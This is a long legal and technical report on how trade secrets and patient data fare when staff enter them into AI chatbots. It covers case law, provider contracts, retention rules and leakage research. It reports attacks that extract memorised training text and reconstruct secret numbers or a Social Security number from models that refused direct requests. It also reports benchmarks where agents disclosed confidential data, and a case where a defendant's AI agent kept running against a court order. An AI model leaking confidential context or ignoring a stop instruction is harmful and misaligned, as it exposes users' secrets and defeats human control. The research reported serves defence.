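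The argument against them is that many of these employees are trying to do their jobs. The law generally treats what employees do in the course of their work as the employer's own acts. Sundstrom's former employers accused him of taking their information for himself, but an accountant who pastes unpublished figures into a chatbot to find an arithmetic mistake is working for the company, so a provider could argue that the company itself disclosed the figures.

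A court would probably ask what the employer had allowed. If the employer had told staff not to put such figures into personal accounts, it could argue that the accountant acted without authority. That would be harder to argue if managers knew about the practice and ignored it, or if they set a deadline on the assumption that the accountant would use a chatbot.

The employer's wider precautions would count too. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a decision that confidentiality agreements in employment contracts may be enough on their own, at least when a court is deciding whether a case can go ahead. They may not be enough at trial, because what counts as a reasonable precaution depends on the threat. Chambers says measures that would stop a stagecoach robbery are probably not reasonable against digital piracy. A 2026 National Law Review article says employers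 designed their usual safeguards for thumb drives and disgruntled employees, but a well-meaning engineer can now send a large body of data to an AI provider in seconds.

IPWatchdog recommends a written ban on using personal AI accounts for company work, backed by access controls and training. It advises against banning AI altogether, because employees will find ways around a ban on tools that make them much more productive. It also warns that staff who accept consumer terms can commit their employer to letting the provider train on company data. That depends on their authority to bind the company, and few companies authorise junior staff to sign away rights in a formula.

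### Rulings and complaints since May 2026

The closest recent case is *Capconvert v. Brown*, which began in the first half of 2026. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, accused its former employee Benjamin Brown of secretly building a rival firm, Signyl, before he left, and of using Capconvert's confidential information to develop Signyl's AI models. On 26 May a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the court thought Capconvert was likely to win. A further ruling followed in July.

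The record includes what appears to be a prompt to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. According to *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026), a blog post on the case, the prompt included a statement that the agent had broken its most important rule on 26 February 2026 and "nearly destroyed Ben's career". Brown said the purpose was to keep agents away from Capconvert's files. Another bot's output allegedly contradicted the claim that an agent had opened them.

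On 28 July a magistrate judge found that Brown had broken an earlier temporary order, which barred him from using Capconvert's information or any AI agent developed with it. Some of his agents had kept running. Brown said he had told an agent to stop but a background process had continued. The judge held him responsible anyway because it was his job to stop using those agents, according to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026).

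The case gives employers some support, since the court protected Capconvert's information even though a former employee's AI agents had already worked with it. But Faegre Drinker mentions no argument that the agents' use had ended the information's secrecy, so the court may never have considered the point.

In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, filed a complaint against a former senior engineer in New York. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports that he allegedly planned his move to a rival on a Claude account the company paid for. Dorsia says he ignored answers warning that he would be "toast" if he took its confidential information. These are allegations, but they show a practical advantage of company accounts. Dorsia could apparently describe what its engineer had typed and how Claude had answered, whereas Sundstrom's employers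 found out about Otter only because it tried to join a call.

### One copy in a provider's logs

A copy of a dosing formula in OpenAI's logs does not make the formula "generally known", because rival hospitals do not learn it that way. The *Bunner* court accepted that a secret can survive an obscure internet posting, so it should also survive in a chat log that rivals cannot open. Some of the provider's staff can open chats, but they are few and do not compete with the hospital.

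The answer may differ when the secret concerns AI, because a start-up that pastes its unpublished method for training models into ChatGPT gives it to a company that could profit from using it. Trinidad made this kind of complaint, although Tigar did not find that her frameworks were generally known. He relied on her lack of precautions and on *Monsanto*, under which telling a single recipient is enough to end protection.

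An owner who deliberately shares a secret with a public AI platform without safeguards may well lose the right to sue, but competitors still don't know the secret. IPWatchdog therefore goes too far when it calls sharing a secret with such a platform, without safeguards, "legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world." Ropes & Gray, a law firm, is more accurate in saying that the result depends on the platform's terms, technical set-up and confidentiality controls.

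The distinction matters most when an employee pastes a secret into a chatbot without authorisation. If a court doesn't treat the employee's act as the employer's own, the *Monsanto* rule does not apply, and the court has to decide only whether the employer took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and whether competitors know it. A careful employer should pass both tests. The second would be harder to pass if the provider trained a model on the text and the model could reproduce it for other users.

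### Official guidance in Japan

Japan's government has addressed the question more directly than the American courts. A trade secret there must be managed as a secret, useful to the business and not publicly known. The *Management Guidelines for Trade Secrets* (2025), from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), explain these conditions and set out the minimum that a company must do to get legal protection. METI revised them on 31 March 2025, for the first time in about six years. They are not legally binding, according to PwC Legal Japan's legal newsletter *リスク＆ガバナンス法務ニュースレター* (2025).

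The revised guidelines accept that a company can store trade secrets with an outside cloud provider, as long as it still manages them as secrets. But according to Chambers, they suggest that a company may fail this condition if an outside AI service trains on what the company enters.

On this approach, what the provider does with the information matters more than whether it holds a copy. This is a more precise test than the one in *Trinidad*, where the judge did not consider whether OpenAI trained on what Trinidad typed. It also fits the practical risk, because training could reveal a secret to other customers, while storage alone normally does not. However, employers would have trouble applying it to personal accounts because they cannot see which settings their staff have chosen.

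A Japanese court would still look at the company's precautions as a whole. Chambers describes a case involving AIST, a public research institute, in which the court considered physical security, login controls and internal rules together and found that the information had been managed as a secret. The law does not require access logs or training records, but they help show that the rules worked in practice.

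### The formula and the kidney results

The pharmacist used a chatbot to check a dose, so her hospital chain cannot simply compare her to a thief. If the chain had limited access to the formula, made its staff sign confidentiality agreements and told them to use only an approved AI service, it could argue that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the formula secret and that she had acted without permission. Rival hospitals would still not know the formula, and a court would have good reason to keep protecting it. Acting quickly to have the chat deleted would also help the chain.

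If the chain had no rules on AI and knew that its pharmacists used personal accounts, its case would be much weaker. The provider, or a rival that later obtained the formula, could argue that the chain had not taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, or that the chain had disclosed it through an employee doing her job. No court appears to have decided a case like this by early December 2026. A hospital chain in Osaka would also want to know whether the pharmacist's account allowed the provider to train on her chats.

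None of this affects the patient's rights under the GDPR, which protects personal data whether or not it is secret and so has no equivalent of the *Monsanto* rule. The pharmacist accepted the provider's terms only for herself and could not consent on his behalf.

The patient can still ask the chain for a copy of his data, and can also ask the provider if it is a controller, which is likely with a personal account. A clause in the provider's terms that allows training may count against the chain's claim to its formula, but the provider still needs a legal basis to train on the patient's results. If the chain had been careless about personal accounts, it would be less likely to keep its trade secret, and the patient would have a stronger complaint that the chain had failed to secure his data.

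## What contracts with AI providers promise for each kind of information

The pharmacist used her personal account under terms that her hospital chain never saw. If the chain had bought the service itself, it could have signed three agreements with the provider: a main contract, a data processing agreement for personal data and, in the United States, a business associate agreement for PHI. The formula's protection would have depended almost entirely on the main contract.

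### Personal accounts

OpenAI's consumer terms, in force since 1 January 2026, let the company provide, develop and improve its services using what people type, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. Opting out of training does not add a promise of confidentiality, and the lack of such a promise counted against Trinidad.

A court would probably give more weight to OpenAI's warning against entering sensitive information than to the confidentiality obligations it places on contractors who may see chats. A user could argue that OpenAI accepted a similar duty itself by imposing those obligations, but the contractors presumably owe their duties to OpenAI. Google's similar warning and the Anthropic policy in *Heppner* raise the same problem for those companies' users.

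If the pharmacist uploaded her note as a file, deleting the chat may not delete the file. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that the service can save files separately from the conversation, and that the user must then delete the saved copy as well. Courts can also suspend deletion. In 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased.

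### Business contracts

A business contract can supply the duty of confidence that *Monsanto* requires. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI promises to use customers' content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and not to use it to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. A separate clause bars OpenAI from disclosing confidential information, except where the law requires it or to people who need it for their work and have accepted equally strict duties. A newer version of the agreement took effect in January 2026.

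A trade secret holder needs the limits on both use and disclosure. A provider could build the dosing formula into its own hospital product without revealing it to anyone, and a promise of non-disclosure alone might not prevent that.

The contract should also make clear that the customer's prompts are confidential. Older business terms from OpenAI stated that confidential information included prompts and answers. Without such wording, a provider could argue that nobody had told it the formula was secret.

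Other clauses can weaken the protection. Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI may use customers' feedback "without restriction or compensation". A pharmacist who reports a wrong dose and explains in the comment box how the formula works might give OpenAI a licence to use the formula. *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* (Vinti and Choy, 2026), a guide by two lawyers at Proskauer Rose, recommends defining "feedback", "improvements" and "derivatives" narrowly.

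The product's features have their own terms. Users can build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and upload documents for them to draw on. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, anyone who shares a GPT gives OpenAI an irrevocable licence to copy and distribute its contents and make them available to other users. These terms override the main contract where they conflict with it. If a pharmacist built a dosing assistant around the formula and shared it with colleagues, the chain would have to argue about what the licence covered. OpenAI also takes no responsibility for content a customer sends to another company's app through ChatGPT, and does not warrant that content will be secure in its beta products.

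The duty of confidentiality may also end with the contract. The May 2025 agreement does not list confidentiality among the clauses that continue after termination, although it did continue under the older terms. OpenAI must delete the customer's content within 30 days of termination, so the omission matters mainly for copies it keeps for legal reasons or because it suspects abuse. Still, Analog Technologies lost its claim because a confidentiality duty had expired, so a customer should ask for one that lasts as long as the information stays secret.

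The agreement also caps what a customer can recover if OpenAI breaks its confidentiality duties. The customer can claim lost profits, but no more in total than it paid in the previous twelve months, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The version that ConductAtlas archived in August 2026 still includes the cap. A chain that paid $80,000 a year for the service and lost a formula worth $5 million could normally recover no more than $80,000.

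The May 2025 version treats the patient's half of the note differently. Customers indemnify OpenAI against claims about their content, so if the patient sued OpenAI over his kidney results, the chain might have to cover OpenAI's costs and any damages. The cap does not apply to indemnities.

### How long copies last

Businesses can have shorter and firmer retention periods than individuals. OpenAI's API lets customers' own software use its models. The company removes what customers send through the API after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data, according to its July 2026 privacy page for businesses, as quoted by ConductAtlas. In ChatGPT Enterprise, workspace administrators decide how long to keep conversations.

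Providers can change these pages. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI widened the exception for deleted Enterprise conversations, according to a before-and-after comparison by ConductAtlas (2026). Before, it kept them beyond 30 days only when the law required it. Now it may also do so when "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm. This exception might matter to a hospital, because a pharmacist's question about toxic doses could plausibly set off a safety check. A customer that needs a fixed limit should have it written into the contract.

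The strictest option is zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI offers this to eligible API customers, except that it still retains images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. A children's hospital that sends clinical photographs would have to consider the risk that one is flagged by mistake.

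Providers have been reluctant to stop keeping copies of what people ask their strongest models, because harmful intentions may only show across several requests. During 2026 Anthropic required at least 30 days' retention for its strongest models on every platform that offered them, which ruled out zero retention. For certain models, companies using Claude through Amazon's cloud, AWS, had to instruct AWS to keep their data and share it with the model's developer. A company that had negotiated carefully with Amazon could therefore still have had a second copy of its data held by Anthropic.

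After complaints from business customers, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement for Fable 5.1. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic plans to leave the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and will offer eligible customers zero retention until that system is ready. OpenAI announced a similar system in August 2026. Its automated checks can look across a customer's stored requests, but OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

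Vinti and Choy warn that a zero-retention service, which stores nothing, cannot draw on earlier conversations, and that this may make the arrangement impractical. Zero retention also doesn't replace a confidentiality clause, because the provider still handles the formula while answering.

### Why privacy contracts miss the formula

The GDPR requires a controller to have a contract with any company that processes personal data for it. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, and return or delete them when the service ends. In the addendum to its business agreement, effective since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) commits to report breaches without undue delay, help the customer answer requests from the people concerned, and give the customer 30 days to object to a new subcontractor. But these duties apply to "Customer Data", which the addendum defines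 as personal data.

The addendum would oblige OpenAI to tell the chain that an intruder had copied a file if the file held the patient's name and results along with the formula, but not if it held only the formula. The chain would learn that its formula had been taken only because the patient's data was taken with it. Good privacy practice can therefore remove some of the formula's protection, because a pharmacist who deleted everything that could identify the patient before pasting the note would take the formula outside the addendum.

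The addendum may not fully suit the kidney results either. Its schedule states that the parties do not intend to transfer sensitive data unless a user includes it unexpectedly. A hospital that plans to send health data every day should have that line changed.

In the United States, HIPAA requires a business associate agreement before a vendor handles protected health information (PHI) for a hospital. The agreement limits how the vendor may use the information and requires it to report any use the agreement doesn't allow. OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers to enter PHI until they have signed its healthcare addendum, and some OpenAI services are unsuitable for PHI even then. Under OpenAI's service terms, the addendum applies to its healthcare product "to the extent that" the customer sends PHI. A dosing formula on its own is not PHI, so a hospital with a signed addendum still needs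 a confidentiality clause for its business secrets.

### "De-identified" and "aggregated" data

Some contracts let a vendor keep or analyse customer data once it has removed anything that identifies a person. HIPAA lets a vendor acting as a business associate de-identify patient records if its agreement with the hospital permits this, and then no longer restricts what the vendor does with the de-identified records. The GDPR likewise does not apply to truly anonymous data.

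A vendor with the right to use de-identified data to improve its products could strip the patient's name, dates and record number from the pharmacist's note and keep the rest without breaking HIPAA. Even if this fully protected the patient's identity, the remaining text would include the entire formula.

Aggregation can expose secrets too. Suppose four timber merchants use the same pricing software, and its maker publishes the average discount they give to builders. The figure identifies no person, but each merchant can use its own discount to calculate the exact average of the other three.

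OpenAI's data processing addendum shows what privacy law requires of a company that handles de-identified data. Where US privacy laws apply, OpenAI must take steps to prevent anyone from linking the data to a particular person or household, must not try to re-identify the data, and must hold recipients to the same rules. These duties don't protect a trade secret such as a formula, because it isn't linked to a person.

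The July 2026 version of OpenAI's business privacy page also lets the company run customers' data through automated classifiers, including "to better understand how our services are used". This could produce statistics that name nobody but still show, for instance, that a small biotechnology firm had begun asking about a particular disease. That purpose seems broader than the uses listed in the Services Agreement. A customer could remove the doubt by having the contract's limits on use also cover anything the provider derives from the content, whether or not it identifies anyone.

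### The minimum terms in *Morgan*

In *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado set out the contract terms an AI provider must accept before a litigant may give it confidential material, whether trade secrets or personal data. Morgan, who was representing himself in the discrimination suit, had apparently put his former employer's confidential documents into an AI tool. The protective order covered medical details and personnel records as well as trade secrets. Both sides wanted to add a clause on AI but disagreed about the wording.

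Morgan proposed allowing tools that ran in a "secure, closed-circuit environment", provided their terms did not permit training or review by the provider's staff. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell thought this dealt mainly with break-ins, when much of the risk came from what the provider itself might do. She thought V2X had designed its version around its own contracts with AI companies. On 30 March 2026 she wrote her own clause, which lets a party put confidential material into an AI service only under these conditions:

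- The contract must prohibit the provider from storing or using the material to train or improve its model.
- The provider may disclose the material to a third party only if the service depends on it, and the third party must accept equally protective duties.
- The party must have a contractual right to have the material deleted on request.
- The party must keep written documentation of these protections.

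She acknowledged that this would rule out most, if not all, free and cheap AI tools for confidential material and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. She also ordered Morgan to name any tool he had used with V2X's documents.

Her reasoning was more generous to chatbot users than Rakoff's in *Heppner*. She compared AI services to Gmail, whose users do not give up all privacy just because Google stores their messages, and thought people could reasonably expect some confidentiality from a chatbot. She still required a contract for the documents. A trade secret holder is in a similar position, because a user's expectation of privacy does not by itself put a duty on the provider.

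The list sets only minimum terms. It sets no deadline for deletion, requires no notice of a leak, and omits the limit on human review that Morgan had suggested. Those omissions may be tolerable for documents in a lawsuit, but a hospital might want to keep a formula secret for decades. Ropes & Gray recommends terms that also restrict human review and let the customer audit the provider.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement appears to meet the first condition and most of the second. Deletion on request is less certain, because the agreement guarantees deletion only after termination. A company relying on the ordinary controls for deleting chats would have to show that those controls gave it a contractual right to deletion.

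In July 2025, a federal court in Minnesota barred confidential material from all generative AI platforms, with no exception for enterprise tools, according to the law firm Fredrikson. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Texas business court drew on *Morgan* in June 2026 when it ordered a litigant to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT. *Morgan* is the more useful model for businesses because it focuses on what the provider has agreed to do.

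### Whether an enterprise licence is a reasonable measure

A good contract puts the provider under a duty of confidence, which addresses the *Monsanto* rule. The owner must also show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and a court considers everything it did. In April 2026, IPWatchdog called it an open question how much an enterprise licence counts towards those measures, though it thought there was legal support for counting it.

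Its main argument is an analogy with consultants. Courts have long accepted a confidentiality agreement with a consultant as a reasonable measure to protect trade secrets, and an enterprise licence that bars training and disclosure does much the same job. Independent auditors also check the security controls behind these accounts, but rarely those on a consultant's laptop.

Providers may keep some copies to monitor for abuse, and IPWatchdog notes that Anthropic did so even under its zero-retention arrangement. This is a fairly weak objection, because a consultant who has signed a confidentiality agreement keeps notes too. It would be more serious if the provider's duty of confidentiality ended while it still held the copies.

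Personal accounts are a bigger problem, because a licence does not cover the chatbots staff already have on their phones. It helps indirectly by giving staff an approved alternative.

Vinti and Choy also warn of risks inside the company. If an approved AI tool saves its answers in a folder that everyone can open, a formula may reach staff who don't need it. An AI tool with overly broad access to the company's files can cause the same problem. A company with a licence, access limits and training records would therefore be in a much stronger position than one with only a licence.

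### Clauses for each half of the note

The hospital chain could ask for the following terms before letting its pharmacists paste such notes into an AI service.

| | Kidney results | Dosing formula |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Data processing agreement in the EU, business associate agreement in the US | Confidentiality clause in the main contract that expressly covers prompts, files and answers |
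| Use | Only on the chain's instructions | Only to provide the service to the chain, with no training or product analysis |
| De-identified copies | Only with the chain's written permission | None, including anything derived from the formula |
| Human review | Named purposes only, by people bound to confidentiality | The same, with nobody who works on competing products |
| Leaks | Notice in time for the chain to meet its own reporting duties | The same notice, even if no personal data leaked |
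| End of contract | Return or deletion, with duties continuing for any copy that remains | The same, with confidentiality lasting as long as the formula is secret |
| Feedback | No right to use patient data in it | No licence to the formula |
| Compensation | Chain's indemnity excludes the provider's own failures | Cap based on the formula's value instead of annual fees |

The provider is likely to resist the last row most, because its fees don't reflect the value of what customers type. Large hospital chains can negotiate, but a single pharmacy will usually have to accept the standard contract or find another provider.

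A chain that obtained only the privacy terms could still use the service for patient data and keep the formula in its own software. An American chain with a strong confidentiality clause but no business associate agreement could let its pharmacists check the formula on the service with invented kidney results, so that no patient's data would leave the hospital.

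## How confidential information gets into and out of AI systems

A hospital chain can negotiate every term it wants with one AI provider while its pharmacists use another. The contract's value therefore depends on what information staff enter and which services they use. Surveys and monitoring software show both fairly well. There is less evidence about what information comes out of AI systems, and most of it is from laboratory tests.

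### What employees enter

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 48% of employees who use AI at work said they had uploaded company information to a public AI tool. That includes people who had done so only rarely, while 34% had done so sometimes or more often. A similar share, 49%, said they had uploaded copyrighted material or intellectual property to a generative AI tool.

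The researchers questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to the school's *Media and Events* page. They answered anonymously, but the researchers suspect that some still under-reported behaviour that embarrassed them.

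The survey does not show how many uploads contained a trade secret or personal data. Its examples of company information are financial, sales and customer information, so a clerk who pasted a customer's home address would give the same answer as one who pasted an unpublished sales forecast. The question about copyrighted material does not separate out trade secrets either, because a page from a published textbook is copyrighted but not secret.

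Among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, 67% reported using AI in ways that broke the rules, such as uploading sensitive information, compared with 56% where there was a policy on AI and 33% where there was none. The researchers think outright bans may not work. However, employers may have introduced bans because staff were already misusing AI, and employees without an AI policy had no such policy to break.

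Healthcare was among the sectors with the lowest AI use, at 43% to 47% of employees. The researchers found no difference in misuse between industries after accounting for how often people used AI.

Software that checks what leaves company devices can detect uploads to AI tools whether or not employees admit to them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analysed 858,440 events in which such software flagged material going to generative AI tools. Source code was the most common type, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the violations, which would be about 27,000 uploads. In 2023, Samsung restricted generative AI tools after engineers reportedly pasted source code into ChatGPT.

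Verizon also found that 67% of people using AI services on company devices used non-corporate accounts. Those people were probably on consumer terms, under which the provider may owe no duty of confidence. The share of employees who regularly used AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year, so the Melbourne survey probably understates how much information they enter now.

Verizon sells security services, which gives it a reason to emphasise such risks. Its counts also depend on the rules each company has set and on what the software can recognise. A source code file is easier to detect than a formula written out in a sentence, and none of this software would detect what a pharmacist types on her own phone.

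### What breach-cost studies measure

IBM's annual study of data breaches counts breaches of personal data and intellectual property separately, though it covers all breaches, whether caused by hacking, human error, IT failures or something else. For the study, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed more than 3,500 people at 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), 52% of the breaches involved customers' personal information, 35% employees' personal information and 32% intellectual property.

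Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) puts the cost of a breach at $192 for each customer record and $196 for each record of intellectual property. These figures measure very different things, though they are almost equal. A customer record usually describes one customer, so a shop that loses 50,000 of them can estimate its loss by multiplying. A secret formula may fill a single record and be worth far more than $196. The study's main costs are detecting and escalating a breach and losing business afterwards, and these also fit a leak of customer data better than a rival's secret use of a formula.

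The figures closest to the pharmacist's case concern "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Incidents involving shadow AI reached 43% in the 2026 study, up from 20% a year earlier, and the resulting breaches cost $5.39 million on average, against $4.99 million for all breaches. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that, in the 2025 edition, customers' personal information featured in 65% of shadow AI incidents and 53% of all breaches, and intellectual property in 40% and 33%.

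Emerging Europe points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and security automation products that the study's findings favour. The organisations were not a random sample, and Ponemon estimated the costs instead of taking them from financial records. The 2026 report also gives the rise in American costs as 13% in one place and 11% in another. The study is reasonable evidence that breaches often involve both kinds of information, but poor evidence of what losing a particular secret would cost.

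### Text that a model has memorised

Attackers can reconstruct training data from a model's answers because models memorise some of their training text. These attacks were the most expensive AI incidents in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), at an average of $6.07 million. The report describes them as a risk to both personal and proprietary information but does not give a separate figure for each.

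For the pharmacist's note to reach a stranger this way, the provider would have to train on her chat, which depends on her account and settings. Any filtering before training would have to leave the details in place, and the model would have to memorise the passage instead of learning only general patterns from it. Someone would then have to enter a prompt that made the model reproduce the passage, and recognise what it was.

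Researchers have shown that models memorise passages from their training text and that outsiders can extract them. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and computer code. Some of these passages had appeared in only one training document. Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT in 2023. The text in these experiments came from the public internet, so the results are better evidence about personal data than about trade secrets.

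Models are more likely to memorise a passage that appears repeatedly in their training data, so a formula that one pharmacist pastes into a chatbot once is at less risk than one that twenty colleagues paste every week. A memorised formula is also harder to verify than a memorised phone number, which a stranger can check by dialling it. A rival who got a dosing formula from a chatbot would not know whether it was a hospital's tested method or something the model had made up.

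Companies can create the same risk themselves by fine-tuning a model, or giving an existing model further training on specialised data. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models*, warn that this data may include health records, which the model could then reveal. If the hospital chain fine-tuned a model on its treatment records and internal guidelines, the model could reveal both the patients' details and the formula to anyone allowed to use it.

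A model can also reveal personal information that nobody entered. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 inferred personal attributes of Reddit users from their posts. Its first guess was right 84% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95% of the time. An inference about an identifiable person is personal data under the GDPR, whatever the source. A company has much weaker grounds for complaint if someone uses a model to work out its trade secret from public material, because independent derivation is lawful.

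### Secrets in a model's context

Information in a model's context can leak into its answers even if the model was never trained on it. A builders' merchant might give its customer chatbot the lowest price it will accept for bricks and instruct it not to reveal that price. Models now often refuse to state such a secret, but experiments published in 2026 found traces of secrets in answers to unrelated requests.

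In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but one written with the secret word "lighthouse" described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Each model then read two of its own stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret word. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and Llama 4 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Opus had up to 20 attempts to name the word, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials.

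When told to avoid anything connected with the word, most of the models steered so far from it that this also gave information away. The effect disappeared in short jokes, and in five-paragraph essays only Llama 4 clearly showed it. Holtzman and West suggest that a rigid format leaves less room for the secret to influence the writing. Most business answers are probably closer to essays than to stories. The paper illustrates the commercial risk with a financial assistant that must not mention its company's shortage of capital, but the secrets in the experiments were all single words, and a story can hint at a word like "lighthouse" more easily than at the terms of an equation.

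Models can also leak secret numbers that they refuse to disclose. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put secret numbers in the contexts of eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The models refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then tried to reconstruct it from the models' answers to harmless requests. They recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus. With two smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, they did no better than chance on numbers of four digits or more.

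They also tested their method on personal facts, such as health conditions and financial events, that Opus held in its memory of a fictional user. From routine answers, the method detected 64% of the facts that were present, compared with 8% for an AI judge that only read the text for disclosures. But it also raised many false alarms, and when the researchers limited these to the judge's low rate, it detected 14%. In a separate test, attackers sent crafted messages to a realistic personal assistant running on Opus and recovered a full nine-digit US Social Security number in about three-quarters of trials.

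The method for reconstructing numbers worked only if the attacker knew the secret's length and the company's instructions named the value to protect. On Opus, the attack recovered 5% of the digits when the instructions contained a one-line confidentiality rule and 64% when they contained a detailed policy. A company might protect a number better by leaving it out of the model's context when the task does not need it.

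Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, they recovered 24 of 50 four-digit PINs, using about 20 lists of random numbers for each PIN after discarding any list that contained the PIN or something close to it. They needed a copy of the model, which outsiders do not have for ChatGPT or Claude. The method worked less well on other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B.

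Most of the secrets in these studies were personal details or credentials. The merchant's lowest price is also a short number, so it may be exposed in the same way, but none of the studies tested this. A dosing formula with several terms would probably be harder to reconstruct.

### Workplace assistants and agents

An agent that can search an employee's email and files may pass on confidential information in plain words, even without an attacker. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, based on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits its setting. For instance, a nurse may tell a patient's doctor, but not the patient's landlord, about an infection.

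One study tested AI agents on 125 office tasks, 25 written by hand and 100 with an AI model. In each, an agent had to gather information with simulated tools such as email and calendars, then write to a colleague, a manager or someone outside the company. By default, the agent could find four items that the recipient needed and four that they should not see. The sensitive items included contracts, source code, salaries, patient data, negotiation drafts and board minutes. Another AI model judged which items the agent's final message disclosed, and agreed with human reviewers in 83% to 91% of cases.

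All nine models disclosed something they should have withheld in a substantial share of tasks. The table gives results for five of them.

| Model | Tasks with a sensitive disclosure, all recipients | When writing to a superior | When writing to an outsider | Needed information passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% | 28% | 25% | 87% |
| o3 | 32% | 42% | 19% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 36% | 17% | 93% |
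| Grok-3 | 51% | 64% | 46% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 21% | 15% | 53% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks safest partly because it left out nearly half of the information the recipient needed. Models that passed on more useful information also tended to disclose more sensitive information. OpenAI's newer models did not improve steadily on GPT-4o, and larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. Asking GPT-5 to reason for longer helped only slightly.

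Ordinary requests led to more disclosure of sensitive information. GPT-5 disclosed more when the user told it to be thorough, and the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled when the user listed the sources to consult. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced that share from 28% to 21%, but it also reduced the share of needed information the model passed on from 93% to 81%.

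Fu and colleagues tested business and personal information together and reported most results for the two combined. Their breakdown for Grok-3 shows that it tended to leak personal data to colleagues and superiors, and internal drafts to outsiders. If an agent sends a salary file to a colleague who has no reason to see it, the employer may already have broken the GDPR, but a secret recipe sent to that colleague usually keeps its protection because employees owe their employer a duty of confidence. Messages to outsiders are the greater threat to a trade secret, and GPT-5 made an improper disclosure in about one in six such messages.

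Researchers at the software company Salesforce tested agents that answer customers directly. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *CRMArena-Pro*, built two simulated companies with realistic sales and customer service records. They then wrote questions that an agent should refuse to answer, in three groups:

- Private details of other customers, such as phone numbers and orders.
- Internal operational data, such as how long sales take to complete.
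- Confidential company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing strategies.

With standard instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of the questions. Explicit rules against answering raised refusals to 63% for GPT-4o mini, the highest rate, but only to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2% for Llama 4 Maverick. The rules also lowered some models' success rates on ordinary customer questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's, for example, fell from 39% to 33%.

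Huang and colleagues published a single refusal rate for all three groups. Separate rates could have shown whether agents protect customers' data better than company secrets. The single rate also makes leaks look more common than they were, because an agent that tried to answer and failed still counted as not refusing. The standard instructions didn't tell the agents that the information was confidential, which a careful company would do.

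Both tests used invented companies, and providers have since replaced the models tested. The results still suggest that a business should not rely on an agent's judgement about who may see what. It is safer to limit what each agent can read, since a customer service agent cannot disclose a pricing strategy it has no access to.

### Exposed logs and shared links

AI companies sometimes expose users' stored conversations in full. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from publicizing such findings, but the exposure is not in doubt because DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

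Users have also made chats public themselves, often without realizing it. ChatGPT's sharing feature once had an option that let search engines find a shared chat. In July 2025 Fast Company found thousands of these chats through Google, and OpenAI withdrew the option. The following month Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users pressed its share button.

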